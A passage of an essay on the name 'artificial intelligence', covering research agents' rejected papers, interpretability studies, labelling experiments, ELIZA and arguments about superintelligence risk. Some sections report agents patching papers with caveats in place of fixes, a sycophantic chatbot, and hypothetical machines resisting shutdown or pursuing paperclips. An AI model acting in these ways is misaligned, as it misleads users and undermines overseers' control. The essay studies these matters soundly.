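They gave one paper 2 out of 6, meaning "reject", and the other 1, meaning "strong reject". The agents had done all of the engineering, including repairing faulty rented computers, running hundreds of experiments and writing code to reproduce their findings. The authors recognized their own early ideas among the agents' first hypotheses, but the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when the tests failed. The agent looking for a detector gave up on six approaches within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that there was nothing to find. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper,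 called this "a huge leap".

An AI reviewer also read each of the agents' drafts and accepted none of them. It identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, such as the hand-picked examples. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If a student could repeat a criticism accurately but kept revising her essay without fixing the problem, her teacher might conclude either that she had not understood the criticism or that she had understood it but could think of nothing better. Kirgis and colleagues similarly disagree among themselves about whether the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgment or had become stuck on an early conclusion.

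Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures, but both models are older than Astra. The rejections also don't refute Chen and colleagues, who require only what ordinary people and experts can do, because most people could not write an acceptable NeurIPS paper in six days either.

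Still, the combination is odd, because a person who could do all that engineering and began with the same ideas as the specialists would probably know that a handful of examples proves very little. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a general account of why such combinations make machines hard to examine.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into right and wrong. Only one rule is correct, but people go wrong in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake with every haiku. An examiner can therefore choose a small set of questions, called a keystone, that nobody with a mistaken rule would answer entirely correctly. This works only if the test-taker makes human mistakes. A machine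 might answer every keystone question correctly while using a mistaken rule that no human would hold. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were right 94.2 per cent of the time. When the models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time at producing examples and 40 per cent at editing them. The published failure rate for recognizing examples is 55 per cent, but the researchers doubled the error rate on these yes-or-no questions so that pure guessing would count as 100 per cent failure. The models were actually wrong a little over a quarter of the time. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme alternates its rhymes, then filled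 a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme and, when asked, acknowledged that the word did not rhyme.

Some of these failures are less strange than the rhyme failure. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one in correct metre, and nobody calls their understanding a sham. Rhyme is also an awkward test for a program that receives text in fragments and never hears it. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates are a poor guide to what Astra would do. The argument about exams does not depend on the age of the models. A mathematician who solved nearly all of FrontierMath would understand a great deal of mathematics, because no human could solve the problems otherwise. Whether a machine could solve them without understanding is a separate question, which more exam results of the same kind would not answer.

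### Looking inside a model

Researchers can also examine how a model arrives at its answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly with the company's own Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer its state is a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in those numbers would affect the words the model later produces, and averaged the effect over a thousand sample texts. The averaging separates the words the model is generally disposed to produce from those that happen to appear in one sentence. The calculation gives a ranked list of words for any point during a task.

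In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". To complete the sentence, the model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. The word "spider" ranked high in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the part of the model's state that corresponds to "spider" with the part that corresponds to "ant" and left the rest alone, the model answered 6.

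They tried such swaps on 50 questions that needed an unspoken middle step. In Sonnet 4.5, 70 per cent of the swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word. Swapping the answers themselves took effect only in later layers, which suggests that the model had found the animal before the number of legs, and that the numbers for "spider" did not simply contain a trace of "8". With the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the values 21, 42 and 49 came to the top of the list in the order a person would work them out.

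The same representation can also serve several purposes. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "France" with that of "China", its answers about the country's capital, language and continent changed to match. Such swaps worked far better for countries than for number words, and succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials across all categories. In another test, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model evidently uses some knowledge in writing that it does not use in the same way when it reasons or reports.

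This is strong evidence that a language model is not a version of Block's machine, which looks up stored replies. It also answers part of Vannacci's objection that predicting the next fragment explains everything these systems do. In the spider example, the model predicts the next fragment by first identifying the animal. Working through intermediate steps in order looks much like *ratio*. It is less clear that anything in the experiments corresponds to *intellectus*. Someone who grasps what a spider is can draw many conclusions from it, and the model can draw some of them, but a critic who follows Aquinas would say that drawing such conclusions is a consequence of grasping a thing's nature, not the grasp itself.

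Gurnee and colleagues consider their method approximate. It covers only concepts that match a single fragment in the model's vocabulary, and it picks out a small part of the model's activity. An outside check was also desirable because Anthropic was studying its own product. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of several experts whom Anthropic invited to respond. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. He was persuaded that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory, though he was not convinced of every detail.

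The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory of consciousness, which holds that most brain activity happens without awareness and that a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can use. Searle's man in the Chinese room would have been aware of understanding Chinese if he had understood it, so a finding about awareness could matter to that argument. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, hold that being conscious of something consists entirely in its entering the workspace, so on their view an experiment could in principle find awareness in a machine. They called the result a landmark but pointed out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and that its workspace largely lacks the self-sustaining activity found in the brain's workspace.

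Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness, writing in the same collection, did not find the case for a workspace conclusive. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience. Even a conclusive case would probably not have persuaded Searle, who thought that copying what a brain does is not enough to produce what a brain produces.

### Form, meaning and bodies

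Bender raises a more basic objection, about what a machine could learn from text. When the magazine Undark questioned her in late 2026, she argued from the difference between form and meaning, as she had in a 2020 paper with the linguist Alexander Koller. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning connects the marks to something outside language, including what a speaker wants to communicate.

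Bender and Koller imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and one day it cuts the cable and starts replying to one of the islanders itself. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would have no useful answer, because it does not know what the words refer to.

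Current chatbots do give sensible advice about bears and sticks. That hardly refutes the argument, because their training text contains a great deal about bears, written by people who knew what the word meant. But the argument assumed that a bad answer would show the islander something was wrong, and current chatbots don't give one. Bender can still maintain that the "spider" in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments is tied only to other words, such as "web" and "eight", and that a network of words consists entirely of form.

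People blind from birth make that line harder to draw. They know a good deal about colours, for instance that orange is more like red than like blue, and they have learned much of it from what others say. So words can convey some knowledge of things a person has never perceived. But blind people have other senses and learned many words by touching and hearing things, while a model trained only on text has no such starting point. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from more than form, for example from pictures together with text. Many of today's models also train on pictures, and a model that learns by running code gets feedback on whether the code worked. The octopus is therefore more like GPT-3 than like Astra.

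Melanie Mitchell, whom Undark also questioned, doubts that anyone can separate cognitive skill from physical skill. In 2021 she had already listed the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the mistakes of AI researchers. Her doubt applies to Chen and colleagues, who set aside tasks that involve moving about. If Mitchell is right, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 test only part of intelligence, since they require only typing or choosing moves in a game. Astra might still understand the mathematics, but it would be risky to infer from its mathematical results that it also understands why a tall stack of plates is about to fall.

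### What more results could change

Experiments could address both Mitchell's doubt and the puzzle that Kirgis and colleagues found. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. If later agents recognized a weak experiment and started again without prompting, critics who rely on the agents' poor judgment would have to give up that evidence. If much stronger models kept failing in the same way, defenders who infer general ability from exam results would have to explain why. Researchers could also repeat the test of the 32 concepts with current models.

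None of this answers Ross's argument. Gurnee and colleagues' results would be the same if what they call the representation of "spider" stood for spiders until the year 3000 and for ants afterwards. Ross thought that nothing physical could rule out every such alternative, so he would not have expected to find understanding in a model's numbers, whatever their effects.

The findings of Gurnee and colleagues also don't affect Legg and Hutter's position, on the other side of the debate. Legg and Hutter define intelligence by performance, so they would have had to rate Claude just as highly if Gurnee and colleagues had found only an enormous lookup table.

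## Whether the word changes what people expect of the systems

The name "artificial intelligence" might lead people to expect the wrong things of the systems, whatever the systems understand. Tucker stopped using the term partly because she thought people who hear it assume the technology is smarter than they are. If she is right, researchers who ask people about the technology should get different answers when they call it something else.

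Researchers have to test the effect of a system's label separately from the effect of how people describe what it does. A bank could tell a customer that "artificial intelligence" refused her loan, or that a "computer program" did. It could also tell her that the system decided she was a risk, or that her score fell below the limit. If it wrote that a computer program decided she was a risk, it would combine a plain label with a human-like description. Evidence about the effect of labels therefore doesn't show what effect descriptions have.

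What the researchers ask also matters, because people can expect a machine to be very capable and still not trust it. Most of the experiments asked about trust, whereas Tucker's worry is at least as much about what people believe the machines can do.

### One system under different names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues tested the label in two online experiments, mostly with people in Britain. In the first, 397 people each rated one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "robot", without learning what the system was for. They rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the system had, for example, intentions or great capabilities.

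"Artificial intelligence" averaged 2.39 for human-like qualities, compared with 1.76 for "computer program". The label evidently made people more willing to attribute a mind to a machine, although at 2.39 they still disagreed on average. The competence ratings fit Tucker's worry less well. "Artificial intelligence" averaged 4.01, above "algorithm" at 3.74 but below "computer program" at 4.10 and "computer" at 4.23.

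The same people then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The system's name made no significant difference. No term's rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 of a point on a five-point scale, while ratings differed between tasks by as much as 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suggest that a comparison with humans leads people to treat every machine simply as "not a human". This result bears directly on the worry about expectations, because someone who expects too much of AI presumably thinks it can do a job as well as a person can.

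In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about an employee called Chris. In one version he works at a call centre, where the system judges his performance from the content and tone of his calls. In the other he works in a factory, where the system tells him which machine parts to check. Only the name of the decision-maker varied within each version. The table gives the average ratings for trust and fairness, on scales from 1 to 7.

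| Decision-maker | Trust, judging calls | Trust, assigning checks | Fairness, judging calls | Fairness, assigning checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 5.80 | 5.96 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 4.05 | 5.56 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 3.74 | 5.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 3.38 | 5.67 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 3.41 | 5.89 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 3.15 | 5.91 |
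| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 3.00 | 5.62 |

At the call centre, people trusted "artificial intelligence" least and thought it the least fair. They trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" more by about one standard deviation, which psychologists would call a large difference, and "algorithm" more by about half that. "Computer program" scored only slightly higher than "artificial intelligence", and chance could easily explain the difference.

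In the factory, the "sophisticated statistical model" fell to last place in trust, so no name is consistently trusted more than another. The task also mattered much more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher when it assigned checks than when it judged calls. A third measure, seven questions about whether the procedure was just, showed no effect of the name.

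The names also convey different information. "Sophisticated" is praise, "statistical" hints at how the system works, and "robot" suggests a body. A person who trusts the statistical model more may be responding to this information rather than to the tone of the words. Langer and colleagues expect that names would matter less if people also learned how accurate the system was.

Langer and colleagues argue that changing a system's name can determine whether one experiment confirms another. They took their scenarios from a study by Min Kyung Lee, who had called the system an "algorithm" and found no significant difference between it and a manager in the factory task. Langer and colleagues found a significant difference in trust with some names but not with others. However, "algorithm" was one of the names that produced a difference, so the name cannot explain why their result differed from Lee's.

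Langer and colleagues also collected participants' answers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Many participants had probably formed their idea of artificial intelligence from films and news reports. People who now use a chatbot every day may understand the term differently.

### The label in shops and on health advice

Adding "AI" to a product description, which sellers presumably do to help sales, can make people less willing to buy the product. Washington State University's *Using the term ‘artificial intelligence’ in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024) describes experiments by Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu, who surveyed more than 1,000 adults in the United States. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that were identical except that only one included the words "artificial intelligence". The group that read that version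 was less willing to buy the television.

The researchers found the same effect in all eight categories of products and services they tested. It was stronger for purchases people feel anxious about, such as medical devices and financial services. Cicek attributes the effect to a loss of "emotional trust". The university's announcement gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it is hard to estimate how many sales a company would lose.

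This experiment compared the label "artificial intelligence" with no label. The other group read nothing about an algorithm or a computer program in the television, so they may have pictured a simpler machine. The buyers who turned away might have objected to the technology itself, perhaps because they thought it would record what they watched, and a different name might have put them off just as much. MMC Ventures had found that start-ups classed as AI companies raised more money than other software firms, so a label that attracts investors may put off shoppers.

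*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) tests separately how a text's label and its actual source affect trust. Some people read health information written by a language model but labeled "human", some read a person's work labeled "AI", and others saw accurate labels. Average trust was 3.80 for texts labeled "human" and 3.67 for texts labeled "AI", a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. People trusted the language model's texts (3.85) more than the human-written ones (3.62), whichever label they saw.

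The readers therefore preferred the machine's writing while marking down whatever they thought a machine had written, and the text affected their ratings more than the label did. The comparison is again hard to apply to the debate about the name, because it contrasts "AI" with a human author. A label that read "computer program" might have reduced readers' trust just as much.

In these experiments, the term "artificial intelligence" mostly lowers trust or leaves it unchanged. That counts against the simple claim that the name makes people trust machines too much. The results don't show that people's expectations are accurate, since a person can also be too suspicious of a good diagnostic program.

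### Descriptions that sound human

The verbs in a description could mislead people even if the label does not. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. Each product had two descriptions, one human-like and one plain. Participants read the human-like description of one product in each pair and the plain description of the other, and had to choose which product they would trust more or which would give its users better results.

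One of the products was Cameron, an app that sorts and answers email. Its two descriptions have much the same structure, so a reader can compare them phrase by phrase.

| Human-like version | Plain version | What a reader might infer from the human-like version | What a reader might infer from the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "powered by artificial intelligence" | "powered by automatic pattern matching" | It resembles the chatbots in the news | It is a simpler, older kind of program |
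| "interprets text" | "classifies text" | It grasps what the sender means | It sorts messages into types |
| "suggests answers" | "synthesizes answers" | It has considered what I would want to say | It puts together sentences in my style |
| "recognizes tasks and deadlines" | "assigns labels to tasks and deadlines" | It will notice a deadline however the sender puts it | It may attach the wrong label |

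A colleague might write, "We should finish this before Anna flies out," which sets a deadline without giving a date. Someone who has read that Cameron "interprets" her messages may rely on the app to notice the deadline and stop checking for herself. The plain version would make her more careful, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. If Cameron ran on a current language model, it might well notice the deadline, and "pattern matching" would lead her to expect too little. She needs to know how often the app misses deadlines, and neither version includes that.

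Some participants did not realize that the plain descriptions were of AI. One chose the plain version of Cameron, saying that with personal data "I'd trust it more than any AI". Another thought a legal program was probably more accurate because it did not use neural networks, although the "weighted networks" in its description were neural networks. Inie and colleagues had wanted to remove the suggestion of a mind, but these readers thought the plain descriptions were of a different kind of product.

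Overall, the wording made almost no difference. People chose the human-like version 51.0 per cent of the time when thinking of their own use, and 50.9 per cent when judging which product would give better results. Bender was one of the four researchers, so the null result is hard to attribute to a wish to defend the industry.

The wording did seem to matter for a few products. In the first of two rounds, recommendation apps and personal assistants described with verbs such as "understands" and "knows" received 56.5 per cent of personal choices over plainly described ones. Inie and colleagues then used this kind of wording for tutoring and shopping apps, which received only 49.8 per cent. They described the recommendation apps and assistants as acting on their own, and these did about as well as before (55 per cent). The kind of product therefore seems to matter more than the kind of verb.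 For drones, people in the first round chose the plain description 57 per cent of the time. People may find a restaurant guide that knows them more appealing than a military drone that seeks out its own targets.

The forced choice makes small effects harder to detect. About four in five people chose the shopping app Shoppr over its rival WardrobEase in the first round, regardless of which had the human-like description. Most of them had evidently decided on other grounds, so the wording could influence few choices. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products and had picked the less harmful one. Still, with almost 5,000 personal choices, a strong general preference for human-like wording would have shown up.

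*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) cites a similar result from Dorsch and Deroy (2025), who found that anthropomorphic language had no overall effect on people's judgments of AI products. The paper concludes from the two null results that effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the question asked. If so, studies should test each technology separately and measure more than trust.

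One experiment with questions about minds did find an effect. Allison Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*, studied 470 adults in the United States who had no special knowledge of computing. (Allison Chen is not the Chen who co-wrote the comment in *Nature*.) Participants watched either no video or a video of up to five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. They then rated on a seven-point scale how far such models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

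People who had watched the companion video credited the models with more of these capacities than the other groups did. Allison Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people and found the same difference. The term "large language model" was used throughout, so the label cannot have caused it.

The machine video explained how a model generates text. It did not make people credit the models with fewer mental capacities, but it did make them less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves.

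These results are compatible with those of Inie and colleagues, since someone may come away from the companion video thinking that a chatbot has intentions, yet trust it no more than before. A five-minute video is also a much bigger intervention than a changed verb. The three videos had the same introduction, conclusion and narrator, but the middle of the companion video gave viewers reasons to think of a chatbot as a social partner, so its effect comes from an argument as well as from wording.

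### ELIZA and the appearance of a mind

All of this assumes that people get their impression of a machine from what others say about it, but they may get more of it from what the machine writes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum found this at MIT with ELIZA, a program he described in 1966, whose best-known version played a psychotherapist.

ELIZA looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and put one of the pieces into a ready-made reply. For instance, it could take the word between "you" and "me" in "It seems that you hate me" and reply "What makes you think I hate you?" When it found no keyword, it used a general remark such as "Please go on." Therapists often talk like this, so users did not expect the program to know anything about the world.

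Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room. Researchers now call this the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify, and compares it to seeing a face in a cloud. People react similarly even without words. In a well-known experiment, viewers watched a film of moving triangles and circles and saw a story of pursuit and escape.

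Weizenbaum called ELIZA "a computer program" in the title of his article, so the effect can occur without the name "artificial intelligence". But he also gave it a woman's name, after Eliza Doolittle in George Bernard Shaw's play *Pygmalion*, and the role of a therapist. Users encountered the fluent text and the human role together, so we cannot tell from this episode how much each contributed.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever point out that the impression of understanding soon wears off with ELIZA but survives a long conversation with a language model, which they consider an important difference. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might only make the illusion stronger. Whether it is an illusion depends on what the systems understand, which is still in dispute. If a language model does understand some of what it reads, the name "artificial intelligence" has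 not misled a user who believes that it does.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) comes close to testing how much a label changes people's opinions of a chatbot that already writes fluently. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them. Some saw a basic notice that it was AI, and others saw no label. The two groups' opinions of the chatbot differed by less than 0.08 standard deviations on every measure.

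Two stronger warnings, one about the chatbot's tendency to flatter and one about its effect on people, lowered trust by between 0.11 and 0.18 of a standard deviation. Neither reduced people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared about them, and the warnings had little effect on whether people took its advice. The eight rounds of sympathetic conversation seem to have influenced people more than the one-sentence warning on the screen.

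Another possible explanation for the null result is that the basic notice gave people no new information, since by 2026 most could probably tell that they were talking to a chatbot. The experiment suggests that the label "AI" adds little once people are using a system they already recognize as a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about how the label affects someone who has never used the system and has to decide whether to buy it.

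Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe such a purchase. An American city of about 900,000 people had announced an AI-powered translator for text messages to its emergency number, with support for 55 languages. Two of Downing's colleagues tried it in Arabic and Nepali, and both had trouble. The translator was set up for Modern Standard Arabic, which people rarely use in text messages. It also read Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The supplier had given the call centre's staff no data on how well the translator worked.

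Court and colleagues partly blame the term "AI", which they think leads people to assume that all such systems have the same abilities and that a system with superhuman intelligence can surely translate. That is plausible, but their study was not designed as an experiment, and the case does not separate the effect of the name from other causes. A brochure that promised "automatic translation" into 55 languages could have misled the same officials, because the number of languages is not a measure of quality. No label could have warned the people texting for help, since the service did not tell them that a machine was translating.

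### What "super intelligence" might do

Researchers could test how the White House's new term affects people's views of the technology by asking similar groups the same questions, with a different name for each group. To separate expectation from trust, they should ask both how often the technology would read X-rays correctly and whether hospitals should use it for that purpose. They could also tell another group the system's actual error rate to see whether the name still matters to people who have that information.

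Researchers would also have to account for people's opinions of President Trump, because a respondent who recognizes "super intelligence" as his term might answer partly about him. In a recent Quinnipiac University poll, 25 per cent of voters were satisfied with his approach to AI and 58 per cent were dissatisfied. Researchers could ask people afterwards whether they had heard the term before and whom they associated with it, or run the survey in a country where few people have followed the story.

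eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026) carries AFP interviews with experts. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called it "wishful thinking" to expect a name that misdescribes the technology to improve public opinion. If "artificial" already encourages fear, he said, "super" seems "far more worrisome". Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, said the new name implies going beyond human intelligence rather than simulating it.

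These are informed opinions, but neither man reports a test. Trump thinks that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, while Dube allows that it may make it sound frightening. These guesses would require different remedies. The experiment by Langer and colleagues offers little support for either guess. People responded badly to "artificial intelligence" in the call-centre example, but they responded almost as badly to "computer program", which contains neither word. They may simply have disliked the idea of a machine that judges an employee's tone of voice.

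Their ratings of the terms themselves suggest a more modest prediction. The choice of term most affected how familiar a system seemed, accounting for 44 per cent of the variation in those answers. "Super intelligence" is new to most people as a name for ordinary software, so at first it may confuse them more than it impresses or frightens them. That would fit the rise in "do not know" answers in the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, if the new wording caused that rise.

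An industry lobbyist in Washington told AFP that he expected companies to use the new name "when you're communicating with the administration". If he is right, they will mostly keep using "AI" with their customers.

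## Whether the word changes how risk is judged and regulated

Some critics think the word "intelligence" misleads lawmakers, who have to decide how dangerous the technology is. Mark Mills, who directs an energy research centre, and Julio Ottino, a former dean of engineering at Northwestern University, blame the name for both the fear and the hype in *'Artificial Intelligence' has been misnamed*, an opinion piece of September 2026. They think it leads people to ask whether machines will become conscious or want to hurt us, rather than asking how reliable the systems are and who bears the costs. They also blame it for a political backlash that includes bans on data centres. They point out that nobody calls a car an artificial horse, and suggest that people might judge the technology differently if it were called "expert assistants" or "scientific accelerators".

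Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, similarly objects to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the truth and has had a lapse. Sinha argues that a model produces true and false statements by the same operation. A hospital manager who thinks of false statements as lapses may wait for the supplier to fix them instead of having someone check every summary the model writes.

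People who used other names also worried about what machines might do, which suggests that the name "artificial intelligence" did not cause the fear. In 1951, four years before McCarthy's proposal, Turing wrote that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Häggström, 2021, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*). Mills and Ottino suggest that "cybernetics" would have caused less anxiety, but Wiener, who founded that field, warned in *Science* in 1960 that people might start a machine and be unable to stop it before they found that its purpose was not the one they wanted. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. Opposition to data centres doesn't depend on the name either, since they would use just as much electricity if the systems in them were called "scientific accelerators".

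Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* blames the industry for drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines. It complains that when an Anthropic researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent, hardly anyone asked where the estimate came from. The stories may explain why people believed the estimate, but they do not show whether it is too high.

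It is also not clear that fear of extinction crowds out ordinary regulation. Common Dreams reports that on 3 September 2026, two members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and two others introduced a bill that would have a federal agency publish voluntary standards for using AI agents safely. Even The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, which mocks talk of AI killing everyone, calls it good news that more lawmakers are taking regulation seriously.

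The opposite worry is that people who refuse the word "intelligence" will expect too little of the machines. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, argued this in a 2023 television interview. He granted that language models only predict the next word, but thought that predicting it well requires understanding the sentences before it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an example the same year. A model reads a detective novel up to the point where the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name reliably across new novels, the model has to work out from the clues who did it, so calling it "just autocomplete" would understate what it can do.

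Someone can doubt that this amounts to understanding and still take the warning seriously. A network administrator who thinks of an agent as autocomplete may give it her passwords, because she can't imagine autocomplete finding a way around a restriction. A few people in Inie and colleagues' experiment took "pattern matching" for something simpler than AI, which is slight evidence that plain words have this effect. But Inie and colleagues asked about trust and results, not danger, so neither worry has been properly tested.

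### Danger without understanding

The best-known arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe use "intelligence" in a sense that does not include understanding. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes this passage as a summary of the idea.

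They also quote Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In an endnote, Bostrom disagreed with Searle about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something, but he considered the question irrelevant to his book. In a 2012 article, he had used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or finding good means to whatever end one has. This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition. Good, and Bostrom in 2014, compared machines with people instead, but they also judged machines by what they can do.

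A variation on the Chinese room shows why a lack of understanding would not remove the danger. Suppose the people outside the room run a power grid and follow whatever instructions come out. If the rules lead Searle to send out the Chinese symbols for "disconnect the hospitals", the hospitals lose power even though he doesn't know what he has done.

Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in 2014 and was not worried by it. He argued that a machine could be malicious only if it had real motives, and that it could not have real motives without consciousness. This answers films in which robots hate their makers, but Bostrom's argument does not require hatred, because a machine that only acts as if it has goals can still be dangerous. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that anything with a definite objective "will automatically act as if it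 also has instrumental goals". For example, a robot built to get coffee by whatever plan works best may resist being switched off, whether or not it fears anything, because it cannot get coffee while it is off.

Understanding could still matter indirectly. If Aquinas was right that reasoning needs understanding to check its results, a machine without understanding might keep making mistakes in long projects, as the research agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study did. Such a machine would be less able to carry out a complicated plan against anyone, but that reassurance would depend on its poor performance and disappear if the machine improved. A lack of understanding could also make a capable machine more dangerous, because it might follow the wording of an instruction but miss its purpose.

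### Whether the argument shifts between two meanings

Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven, think the argument for catastrophe nevertheless depends on an ambiguity in "intelligence". They reconstruct it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which includes the risk of human extinction.

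The second premise is Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis". In the standard example, a superintelligent machine whose only aim is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. They think the first is true of general intelligence, the kind humans have but to a greater degree, and the second is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal without evaluating the goal itself. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

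Müller and Cannon then test the argument by using each meaning of intelligence in both premises. If intelligence means general intelligence, the second premise seems false to them. A person brought up to count grains of sand can ask whether this is worth doing and give it up, so a machine that far exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same. If it means instrumental intelligence, they doubt the first premise. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, plays better than any human but threatens nobody, because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider that someone might switch it off, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. They ask why a machine that could think that far beyond the game would not also ask whether winning at Go matters.

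Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, answers that a superintelligent machine could ask this and still keep its goal. If the paperclip machine considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would compare the two goals by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Switching would produce fewer, so it wouldn't switch. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine changed its goal, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for agreeing. It would then change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. All of this reasoning serves a goal, so he concludes that both premises can use the instrumental sense.

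His reply works for a machine that evaluates everything by one fixed final goal. He admits that people may not have final goals, and a system trained on their writing may not have one either. He has shown that a dangerous kind of agent is conceivable, but not that anyone is likely to build one.

Müller and Cannon's objection has a similar gap, because people's ability to reflect on their goals doesn't show that reflection leads to harmless ones. Some very clever people have thought hard about their aims and done terrible things. Müller and Cannon even think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent being might accept them, though they add that extinction need not involve harming anyone. Their objection would remove the risk only if there were moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent being would both discover and act on. Philosophers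 have disagreed about this at least since Hume and Kant, and Häggström leaves part of the question open.

The two sides are closer in practice than their conclusions suggest. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this damage would result from superintelligence.

The word can also reassure people too much, a possibility Mills and Ottino do not consider. Pope Leo's description of intelligence included an orientation towards the true and the good. Anyone who hears "superintelligence" in that sense will imagine something wise and may expect it to be kind, although Bostrom defines it only by ability.

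### One incident in two vocabularies

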